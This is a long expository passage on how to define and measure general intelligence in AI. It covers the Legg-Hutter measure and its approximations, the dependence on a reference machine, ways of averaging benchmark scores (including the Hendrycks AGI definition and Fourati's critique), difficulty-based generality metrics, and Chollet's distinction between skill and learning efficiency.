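Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on which problems the world contains. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes this point about machine learning, and adds that a preference for simple explanations is enough to learn from data that are simple. A measure of general intelligence is still possible under the theorem, but it has to favour some problems over others to separate good systems from bad ones, and its designer has to defend that preference.

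### Approximating the measure

Critics often object that nobody can calculate Υ. A researcher who finds a program for an environment knows that K is at most that program's length, but cannot always rule out a shorter one, because short programs may run for a very long time before they produce anything and no general method can tell which of them will never stop. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, although they can only check for some regularities, and Legg and Hutter want testers to treat intelligence the same way.

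Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built such a test. They generated environments as random programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, and added a ninth symbol to introduce chance. Random sampling produces short programs more often, in the proportions that simplicity weighting requires, so the tester can take a plain average of the rewards. They discarded programs that ran too long. They ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that a system acting at random would score zero.

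They tested several learning programs, most of them on 10,000 samples. With 100,000 turns per environment, the programs ranked as the researchers expected. A program that only averaged the reward for each action scored above random choice, three standard learning algorithms scored higher, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI, scored highest. MC-AIXI lost this lead with fewer turns, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The test gives sensible results for small learning programs, but it doesn't show how the measure would rank a person and a language model.

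Legg and Hutter themselves suggested replacing K with a measure that includes running time. One candidate is Levin complexity, or Kt, which adds the logarithm of the number of steps to the length of the program. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a total of 20 + 10 = 30 bits. Kt is computable because a very slow program cannot have the lowest total. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior also gives less weight to slow programs.

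*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a study of energy efficiency, goes further and replaces the infinite sum with a finite set of tasks weighted by difficulty. This makes the score easy to calculate, but someone again has to choose the tasks and the weights, a choice the universal measure was supposed to avoid.

### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. An environment based on lists has a short program in a language designed for lists and may need a longer one in a language designed for logic. In the earlier example, suppose another reference machine has a 10-bit program for the switch game and a 2-bit program for the card game.

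| | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch game | 1/4 | 1/1024 |
| Maze | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Card game | 1/1024 | 1/4 |
| Score of the system that solves only the switch game | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Score of the system that solves the maze and the card game | 0.063 | 0.313 |

The ranking reverses, although neither the systems nor the environments have changed.

The usual defence is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other given a translation program, so switching machines can lengthen the shortest program for an object by at most the length of the translator. A thousand-bit translator hardly matters for a billion-bit string. But Υ uses the lengths as exponents, so each bit of difference can double or halve a weight, and the 8-bit change in the example multiplies or divides a weight by 256.

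A constant difference in length does little harm to prediction. A system that predicts a computable sequence sees the next digit whether or not it guessed correctly, so it can recover from a bad starting point after a limited number of extra mistakes. An acting system sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter use this contrast between predicting and acting to show that AIXI can have no invariance theorem.

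The construction starts with any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. It adds an environment that looks normal as long as the system follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after any other action. It then uses a reference machine that gives this environment about half of the total weight. An AIXI built on that machine does nothing as long as it expects more than a tiny reward for doing so. It never learns whether acting would really end its rewards, because doing nothing produces the same observations either way. If a sufficiently bad policy replaces doing nothing, the resulting AIXI scores close to the minimum on a measure based on an ordinary machine.

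The measure can also be rigged through the choice of machine. A machine could give a weight of 0.999 to one environment, where AIXI's usual first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward. The ordinary AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every system that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

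These machines are contrived, and Legg and Hutter had already suggested allowing only simple ones. They expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent systems. Legg and Veness offer some evidence that a natural choice works. The first machine they tried, BF, gave a sensible ranking, and small changes to it, such as more symbols on the tape, left the results much the same. They acknowledge that this is only one data point. The variants were also closely related, so the experiment is little evidence of how results would compare between two simple machines of quite different designs.

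Nobody has found a neutral way to decide which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to derive a stable set of weights from how easily universal machines imitate each other, but proved that none exists. Another proposal accepts only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine. This just moves the choice to the standard machine, as Leike and Hutter observe and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats.

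Changing AIXI is easier than repairing the measure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, in which a system picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. A system that sometimes tests the threat can find out that the threat is empty. Exploration helps with bad starting beliefs, but the score still depends on the weights the tester chose. Exploration can also be dangerous. Leike and Hutter note that one such system has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to turn out badly.

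Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives up on a culturally neutral reference machine and uses a language model instead. His test consists of sequences to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". A bare Turing machine would need a program containing the countries' names, but a language model only needs the phrase "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The number of bits a phrase counts for depends on the probability the model assigns to it after reading the sequence, so a phrase with a probability of 1/1024 counts as 10 bits. Hernández-Orallo then adds the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model processes, as in Kt.

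Twelve language models took the test, and they tended to do worse on more complex items, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between an item's complexity and their success on it. Their results also had a correlation of 0.76 with a general index of AI capability from the research organisation Epoch AI. This suggests that a reference machine with human knowledge can give useful measures of complexity, at least for testing other language models. But a sequence of countries is simple only to someone who knows the map, so the test is not neutral between species and cultures in the way that Legg and Hutter wanted. The test also has no interaction, so Legg and Veness's criticism that an earlier test of this type left out exploration applies here too.

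### The weight of very simple environments

An environment's weight halves with every bit in the shortest program that describes it, so an environment with a 30-bit program has a weight of about one billionth. A realistic environment with rooms, people and conversations would need a far longer program, so success there could hardly affect Υ. A system could therefore raise its score more by mastering a few trivial games than by learning medicine.

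Legg and Veness partly answer this question with a sample of 200,000 BF environments. Almost 40 per cent had programs of ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. Each long program is rare, but there are so many that their combined weight is large. The researchers found programs of fewer than five symbols dull and many of those with around 30 incomprehensible. A system cannot get a very high score from the dull ones alone. However, these figures may overstate the variety of environments, because a long program can describe an environment that a much shorter program also describes, and the test doesn't detect this. An incomprehensible environment also doesn't have to resemble anything people care about.

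A different reference machine could bring the weights closer to ordinary life. Legg and Veness consider one with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, so that a short program could move an object. In the extreme case, the machine would resemble the real world so closely that each task would be weighted by how often it actually occurs. They didn't build one, because such machines are much harder to develop. The designer would also have to decide which parts of the world to include, and a machine modelled on an office would favour different systems from one modelled on a forest.

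The principle behind the weights is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter's argument is circular, since they choose the weights so that systems that use the razor will do well. High scores for such systems therefore cannot show that the razor is a good rule for our world. Showing that would require separate evidence that the world is simple in the relevant sense, such as the success of short physical laws.

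### Short problems that are hard to solve

Some environments have short programs, but no practical system could succeed in them, however general it is. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns an input into a string of fixed length, say 256 bits. The hash is quick to calculate, but if the function is secure, nobody knows a way to find a matching input that is much faster than trying inputs one by one. An environment could show a system some inputs with their hashes, then show it the hash of a new random input and reward it for finding a match. A computer that tried a trillion inputs per second would need more than 10^57 years on average.

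The program for this environment is short, since it only has to pick inputs, calculate hashes and compare them. It therefore gets more weight than most realistic environments, even though all practical systems score almost zero on it. Using Kt instead of K wouldn't change this much, because Kt penalises environments that are slow to run, and this one runs quickly even though it is slow to solve. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it could work out the function from the examples and check every input before answering.

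This is a problem for anyone who thinks a general system must solve every simple task. It matters less when Υ is used to rank systems, because all practical systems lose the same points. Legg and Hutter conceded that a theorem limiting the scores of all computable systems would suggest that their definition was too broad. Hash functions don't imply such a theorem, because a computable system with enough time could try every input. They limit only systems that must answer in a practical amount of time, and even that assumes secure hash functions exist, which is unproven.

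Unlimited computing power doesn't help when the information is missing. Suppose one of a million boxes holds a prize. A program can describe this arrangement with about 20 bits for the prize's position plus a fixed amount for the rest, while a random pattern of prizes would take about a million bits. But the prize is still hard to find, because an empty box gives no clue about where it is. If all positions are equally likely, any searcher has to open about half a million boxes on average. Everitt and colleagues prove that even with simplicity weights, the expected number of boxes opened grows in proportion to the total, whatever the strategy. They caution that the proportion may be extremely small, so some strategies could still be far better than others. But they conclude that Kolmogorov complexity alone doesn't capture how hard a function is to optimise, and that researchers need another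 criterion.

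## Turning scores into a measure of breadth

Testing a system on the chosen tasks produces a set of scores, which someone must then turn into a claim about generality. The usual method is to average the scores, but a specialist can have the same average as a system that is fairly good at everything.

### What each average assumes

Suppose three systems take tests in arithmetic, writing and planning. Each system's ordinary average is 0.6, but other ways of combining the scores give the systems different overall scores.

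| System | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven system | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.1 |
| Even system | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. The harmonic mean is 3 divided by the sum of 1/score, and counts as 0 if any score is 0. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places all four rules in one family:

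mean(p) = (average of score^p)^(1/p)

This is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches −∞. Fourati calls p the compensability exponent because it sets how much a high score on one test can make up for a low score on another.

With the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 on any test raises the overall score by the same amount, whatever the starting score, so the specialist's arithmetic and writing fully make up for its failure at planning. This suits a user who can choose a different system for each job. An office could give the specialist its accounts and letters and have a person do the planning.

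The geometric mean gives equal weight to equal proportional gains, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and a single score of zero makes the whole mean zero. This suits tasks in which every step must succeed. In the coffee test, for example, a robot has to find the kitchen, find the coffee and work the machine. If its chances at these steps are 0.9, 0.9 and 0, it never makes coffee. A robot with an independent chance of 0.6 at each step succeeds about one time in five.

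The minimum counts only the weakest result. One clear advantage is that splitting a task into near-copies hardly affects it, so twenty arithmetic tests give much the same minimum as one. But a single task that nobody can do, such as finding an input that matches a secure hash, brings every system down to 0. The rule therefore makes sense only if every task on the list is essential. Fourati also finds it too insensitive for tracking progress, since the overall score changes only when the lowest score does.

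*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses the minimum in a more limited way. It sorts tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and a system's score in each family is its worst result there. To reach a given level, the system must pass a threshold in every family. This avoids combining the scores into a single total, but someone has to choose the families and set the thresholds.

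### Grading performance and generality separately

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, grade a system's performance and its generality separately. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions. Performance is how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists six levels of performance:

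| Level | Name | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | none |
| 1 | Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | better than all people |

The grid also classifies each system as narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts the grid and defines a narrow system as one that handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general system as one that handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) report in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that AlphaGo, the Go program, was graded Virtuoso Narrow AI, while the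 AI systems of around 2024 had only reached Emerging AGI.

Percentiles put very different tasks on a common scale, which an average of raw scores often lacks. But they have to be calculated against a population, and one such as "skilled adults" is much easier to define for chess, where players have ratings, than for summarising a letter. Percentiles also don't show how large the differences between people are. Performance at the 50th and 99th percentiles may be similar in adding up a bill but very different in chess.

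Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the condition for Competent AGI as the 50th percentile across "most tasks", so a system's level depends heavily on what "most" means. Suppose a system reaches the 95th percentile on six tasks out of ten and does no better than an unskilled person on the other four. It is Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging AGI if it means four-fifths. With a bare majority, the rule in effect uses the median, which penalizes very low scores less than the arithmetic mean does. The specialist with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 has a median of 0.9 and would rank above the even system at 0.6.

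*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to a two-way split between narrow and general systems, and propose five levels of generality based on how many tasks a system masters and how diverse they are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* adds a middle category called "broad", for diverse and complex tasks across several domains. These finer distinctions still require a way to count tasks and to tell how different they are.

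A percentile claim also requires test results from people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to *Levels of AGI*, says that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance and do not cover the full breadth of human cognition. It starts from a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities an AGI should match, which brings it closer to testing abilities one by one.

### Ten abilities with equal weights

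The most detailed scheme of that kind is in *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and more than thirty co-authors. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of factor analysis. Factor analysis looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The model has three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, fewer broad abilities above them, and a single general factor, g, at the top. For example, visually scanning a maze is a narrow ability within the broad ability of visual processing.

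The battery has ten domains based on the broad abilities. Each is worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100 per cent counts as AGI. The table shows the points available for each part of a domain and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Parts and their points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
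| Reading and writing | letters and words 1, comprehension 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | text 2, sound 2, vision 4, combinations of senses 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording and detail 3 | 0 | 0 |
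| Long-term memory retrieval | fluency 6, avoiding invented facts 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | ten simple tasks, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **100** | **27** | **57** |

The totals are from October 2025. The project's web page, also called *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only these two models in August 2026, so newer systems have no official score. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an article by some of the co-authors, puts GPT-5 roughly halfway to AGI. But the score cannot show how much work is left, because the missing 43 points may be much harder or easier to gain than the first 57.

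Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but do not fix a set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. The lack of a fixed set makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the questions, but two careful graders may reach different totals. A score of 100 per cent requires mastery in all ten domains, which many people with a degree would not have, so the standard is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests.

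The researchers weight the ten domains equally to give priority to breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 per cent each and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40 per cent equally, GPT-5 would score 74. If those three counted for 5 per cent each, it would score about 49. The weights within domains are just as open to dispute. Planning is worth one point, the same as pointer fluency, which a grader can test by asking the system to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

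### Criticism of the arithmetic mean

Because the total is an ordinary average, high scores in some domains can hide a failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall but 0 on long-term memory storage, leaving it with a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, and recommend reporting the score for each domain as well as the total.

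Fourati argues that the method of averaging should change. He applies the family of means to the ten domain scores and averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. In his table, GPT-5's ordinary average is 58, one point above the published total.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
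| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5 scored 0 on memory storage, so its true geometric mean is 0. The table gives 16 because Fourati replaces every zero with the constant one millionth, which he describes as a minimum detectable competence. With ten domains, a constant a thousand times smaller would halve the result to about 8, and one a thousand times larger would double it to about 31. Nothing about GPT-5 determines which constant to use. The overall figure of 24 also depends partly on this constant.

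Fourati's stricter measure gives more credit for repairing a weakness. In his hypothetical case, raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30 per cent, with its other scores unchanged, adds only 3 points to the arithmetic mean but lifts the geometric mean from 16 to about 55. He also compares his totals with results on other benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, which is closer to his total of 24 than to the arithmetic mean of 58. GPT-4 scored about 6 per cent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, which is close to his total of 7 for that model. These comparisons are weak support for his measure, because benchmark designers choose how hard their questions are, and an easier benchmark would have matched a higher total.

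Scores under the stricter rules also depend on how finely the tester divides abilities. Fourati recalculates GPT-5's domain scores with geometric means of their parts. On-the-spot reasoning falls from 70 to 19 per cent, and auditory processing falls from 60 per cent to almost nothing because the model scored 0 on speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgement. He takes this as evidence that the original scores are inflated. But almost any system has a zero somewhere if the parts are small enough. A deaf person would score 0 on auditory processing, so an exact geometric mean would give them 0 overall, which is clearly wrong as a measure of their general intelligence.

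Much of the disagreement is about whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Fourati cites evidence that weak working memory limits reasoning and learning in people. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI systems can work around some weaknesses, and call this "capability contortions". A model without lasting memory can keep a whole project in its context window, the text it can take in at once, and a model with unreliable recall can search the web. But they say that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. If that is right, the arithmetic mean fits short tasks better than long ones, and no single value of p will suit both.

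### Capability and generality from a difficulty curve

Another way to detect uneven ability is to measure how much a system's scores vary. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, gives the example of two systems that both average 0.8 on five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, with a variance of 0.002. The other scores 1 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth, with a variance of 0.16. The first seems more general, but only if the tasks are about equally hard. If the fifth task is extremely difficult, failing it doesn't suggest that the system is specialised. Any system with limited resources will do better on easy tasks than on hard ones, so some variance is normal.

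*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, a 2021 paper by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, therefore starts from difficulty. A system is fully general, in their sense, if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty. The level may be low. The calculation has five steps:

1. Give each task a difficulty h, and let ψ(h) be the system's success rate on tasks of that difficulty, from 0 to 1.
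2. Calculate the capability Ψ, which is the area under the curve: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.
3. Calculate the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves: H = (∫ h ψ(h) dh) / Ψ.
4. Calculate the spread: S = √(Ψ(2H − Ψ)).
5. Take the reciprocal to get the generality: 1/S.

The expression in step 4 compares the system with an ideal one that solves every task up to difficulty Ψ and none above it. The ideal system has a capability of Ψ, and the average difficulty of its successes, H, is Ψ/2, so 2H − Ψ and the spread are both 0. If a system with the same capability solves some harder tasks in place of easier ones, H and the spread are larger. Multiplying 2H − Ψ by Ψ and taking the square root puts the spread in the same units as difficulty.

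If a system's success rate never rises with difficulty, the system behaves as if it had a limit on the difficulty it could handle, and that limit varied from one problem to the next. Capability is then the average of that limit, and spread is its standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their average.

Here are three systems on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, all with a capability of 5:

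| System | Capability Ψ | Average solved difficulty H | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 | 5 | 2.5 | √(5 × 0) = 0 | infinite |
| Solves half of the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | √(5 × 5) = 5 | 0.2 |
| Solves only the tasks above 5 | 5 | 7.5 | √(5 × 10) ≈ 7.07 | 0.14 |

The middle system could be a specialist that masters half of all subjects and fails at the others. The spread shows this without a list of subjects, because a specialist fails even easy tasks outside its field. But the middle system could also be a generalist that succeeds half the time at everything. Hernández-Orallo's 2018 report separates the two by counting a task as solved only if the expected score passes a threshold, such as 0.7. The generalist then solves no tasks, because its expected score on each is 0.5, while the specialist still solves the tasks in the subjects it has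 mastered.

High generality makes a system predictable. If a completely general system solves one task, it also solves every easier one, so a tester can find its limit with a few well-chosen problems. Capability can also grow without loss of generality. The 2018 report plots two systems with capabilities of about 10.5 and 14.5 and the same spread, 0.25.

Generality alone is a poor measure of general intelligence. A stone solves nothing, so its capability and spread are both 0 and its generality is infinite. A system can also become less general by learning to solve more tasks. If the first system in the table keeps all its abilities and learns to solve every task of difficulty 8 to 10, its capability rises from 5 to 7, but its spread rises from 0 to about 3.5.

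The reciprocal also gives odd results for very narrow systems. A specialist that masters a tenth of the tasks at every level has a spread of 3, which makes it more general than one that masters half of them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues correct this with a normalised version that takes capability into account. It runs from 1 for a system that solves the easiest tasks first, through 0 for a system whose success doesn't depend on difficulty, to −1 for a system that solves only the hardest. The three systems in the table score 1, 0 and −1. Both specialists score 0, but the one that covers fewer subjects has a capability of 1 and the other has a capability of 5. Readers therefore need both numbers to tell a strong specialist from a weak generalist.

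### Tests on people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the method to a wide range of existing and new results. The table gives the average normalised generality for some of the groups they studied, and its correlation with capability. A correlation near 0 means that more capable members of the group were neither more nor less general than the others.

| Test | Who took it | Average normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
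|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 computer systems | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | people, macaques, 6 neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying irises, first difficulty scale | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying irises, second difficulty scale | 419 programs | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 45 video games | 23 AI systems, with a human reference | 0.83 | −0.17 |
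| Physical puzzles | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | people, chimpanzees, orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

In the maze test, participants had to choose a route that collected as many yellow dots as possible. Capability and generality were almost unrelated, and about 13 per cent of participants had a normalised generality below 0, meaning that they did worse on the easier mazes. Some of them may have used a strategy that works only for certain layouts, such as staying near the middle.

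On letter series, two specialised programs that look for regular steps through the alphabet reached high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most people. They solved some difficult series that fit this pattern and failed simple ones that followed another rule. MagicHaskeller, which writes short programs from examples and wasn't designed for letter series, fell in the middle of the human range for both capability and generality.

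For the rats, difficulty was the number of odours they had to remember, up to about 70. Most rats' success depended only weakly on this number, so knowing a rat's capability and the difficulty of a trial was little help in predicting the result. This differs from what researchers often assume, which is that an animal performs well up to the limit of its memory and then fails.

In object recognition, participants saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it showed. People had both the highest capability and the highest generality. The two measures had a correlation of 0.92, but the researchers caution that the study's design may have produced it. The range of difficulties was small, and they compared pooled results for eight groups, with 1,472 people in one and five monkeys in another.

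The correlation between capability and generality was weak in most of the tests, which supports the claim that they are separate properties. The weak correlation also counts against one reading of Spearman's law of diminishing returns, a hypothesis in psychology that general ability matters less among more able people. If this held for generality, more capable groups should be clearly less general, but only one of the two iris analyses points noticeably in that direction. The researchers also report that people tended to be more general than other animals and the AI systems they studied. Those systems came before today's language models, so the results don't measure how general GPT-5 is.

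### Where the difficulty scale comes from

All these results depend on the numbers that the researcher gives to difficulty. Hernández-Orallo's 2018 report points out that capability changes even if the tasks stay in the same order, for example when someone switches to a logarithmic scale. The ranking by generality can change as well. Suppose difficulty is the number of steps in a solution, starting at 1. System P solves every problem of up to 4 steps and half of those between 4 and 8. System Q solves only the one-step problems and half of those between 1 and 4. (For simplicity, the calculation treats steps as a continuous scale and counts everything below 1 as solved.)

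| | Spread of P | Spread of Q | More general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty = number of steps | 2 | 1.5 | Q |
| Difficulty = number of times the steps double from 1 | 0.5 | 1 | P |

Hernández-Orallo prefers difficulty scales with additive units, so that a task of difficulty 6 takes twice the resources of a task of difficulty 3. This is sensible when everyone agrees on which resource to measure, but time, memory and solution length are all possible choices, and they may give different scales.

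The iris data show the effect with real programs. The task is to tell three species apart from the measurements of their flowers, and the same programs were scored on the same data using two reasonable scales of difficulty. On the first scale, a flower is hard to classify if its closest neighbours in the data belong to another species. On the second, it is hard if a decision tree needs many questions to reach it. On the first scale, the most capable program was a neural network and the most general was a type of decision tree. On the second, the most capable was a linear discriminant and the most general was a support vector machine.

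Researchers can also estimate difficulty from results, treating a task as hard if most participants fail it. This works for almost any test, but the scale depends on who took part. People find long multiplication hard and folding laundry easy, so on a human scale a calculator solves hard problems and fails easy ones. Its normalised generality would be below 0. On a scale based on simple machines, arithmetic would be among the easiest tasks and laundry among the hardest, and the same calculator would look like a weak generalist.

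Scales of this type can also make systems look more general than they are. For the video games and both primate studies, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues turned each score into a series of passes and fails at increasingly high marks. A system that passes a high mark on a game automatically passes all its lower marks too. The method itself therefore probably produces some of the high generality in these rows of the table.

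A difficulty scale based on the tasks themselves does not depend on a population. For the letter series, the researchers used Levin complexity, which combines the length of a program with its running time. The 48 people had an average normalised generality of 0.45 on this scale, so a purely computational measure predicted fairly well which series people would find hard. The researchers hope that a single measure of difficulty may be possible for all tasks. But letter series suit this approach unusually well, because each one follows a short rule that can be written as a program. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate the difficulty of calming an angry customer or judging whether a letter is sincere.

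Even a perfect difficulty scale would not settle which tasks to include at each level. The success rate ψ(h) is an average over all tasks of difficulty h, so splitting a task into several still affects it. If one of the five tasks at every level from 0 to 10 is a sum, a calculator that solves only the sums has a capability of 2. Dividing each sum into twenty kinds raises its capability to 8.3, while its normalised generality stays at 0.

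## Performing tasks versus learning new ones

A success curve shows which tasks a system solves, but not whether the system worked out the answers or somebody stored them in advance. Many researchers consider this difference the core of general intelligence, and they object to any definition that depends on scores alone.

### A machine that looks up every answer

The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His imagined machine has a typed conversation of limited length with a judge. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits within the limit. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It talks as well as a person on any subject, but only by searching a list. Block concluded that the only intelligence behind the replies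 is that of the programmers.

The list would be impossibly long. If the judge made ten remarks and chose each from only 1,000 possibilities, the programmers would have to prepare for 1,000^10 = 10^30 conversations. Block needed the machine to be only logically possible, because he was arguing against the view that intelligence consists in behaving intelligently. Someone who defines intelligence by scores has to call Block's machine intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept that a table of AIXI's stored moves would also count as intelligent.

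In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet describes a practical variant of the machine, a program that stores situations with good responses and answers a new situation by finding the most similar one in its store. It generalises a little, because the match doesn't have to be exact, but more data never makes it generalise further. Developers can still make it master any task for which they can generate unlimited examples, such as a video game, by filling the store densely enough.

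Chollet says developers can "buy" skill in this way with data, or with built-in knowledge, as the makers of Deep Blue did. His main example of using data is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it. OpenAI Five also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters.

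Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, probably using abilities that would help with other tasks. Chollet thinks this explains why chess once looked like a test of intelligence. We can't infer the same abilities in a machine that acquired the skill in a different way.

### Asking how much a system learns

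*AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, draws a related distinction between two ways of getting machines to do many things. In the task-based approach, developers train or design a system for each task. Ngo compares this to electricity, a general technology that engineers still have to adapt to each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system does new tasks with little or no training on them, by drawing on what it learned elsewhere. The second approach might matter for jobs like running a company. A machine can't practise being a chief executive for thousands of careers, so it would have to use skills it learned from other work.

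A total score across tasks doesn't distinguish systems that can learn new tasks from those that can only perform the tasks they were trained on. A company that trained a separate model for each of a thousand jobs could match the score of a single model that learned each job in its first week on it. The difference would appear only when a new job was created, because the company would have to train another model to do it.

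Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares advise people to ask how much something learns instead of how much it knows. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine two women who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her usual trips, so a test of those trips would rank her first. Beth does better on every other trip and could plan a way around rush-hour traffic.

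Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with game programs. Deep Blue couldn't play draughts or Go, but a variant of the first algorithm to master Go later broke records in chess, and the algorithm also did well at Atari video games. They count this as more generality, though still much less than a system would need to fetch milk from a shop. The general system in this example is the training procedure, since a network trained on Go plays only Go.

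Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal account of generality. Informally, they describe it as the ability to predict and steer in a wider range of environments, which is close to a task-based definition. They treat learning as the best evidence of that ability. Humans must have learned to build moon rockets, for example, because our ancestors never had to build them and so can't have passed on the skill in their genes.

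### Chollet's formula

*On the Measure of Intelligence* makes learning part of the definition. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little experience and built-in knowledge it needs to become good at new tasks. His formalism separates the "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces for a particular task. A training algorithm is an intelligent system, and the finished network that plays one game is a skill program. The calculation runs as follows:

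1. **Scope.** Choose the tasks. Give each one a value, ω, and a level of skill, θ, that counts as solving it.
2. **Yardstick.** Take the shortest program that reaches this level on the task. Its length in bits is the unit for the next three quantities.
3. **Priors, P.** Find how much of the information in that program the system already contains before training. P is this amount as a share of the program's length, from 0 to 1. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly counts.
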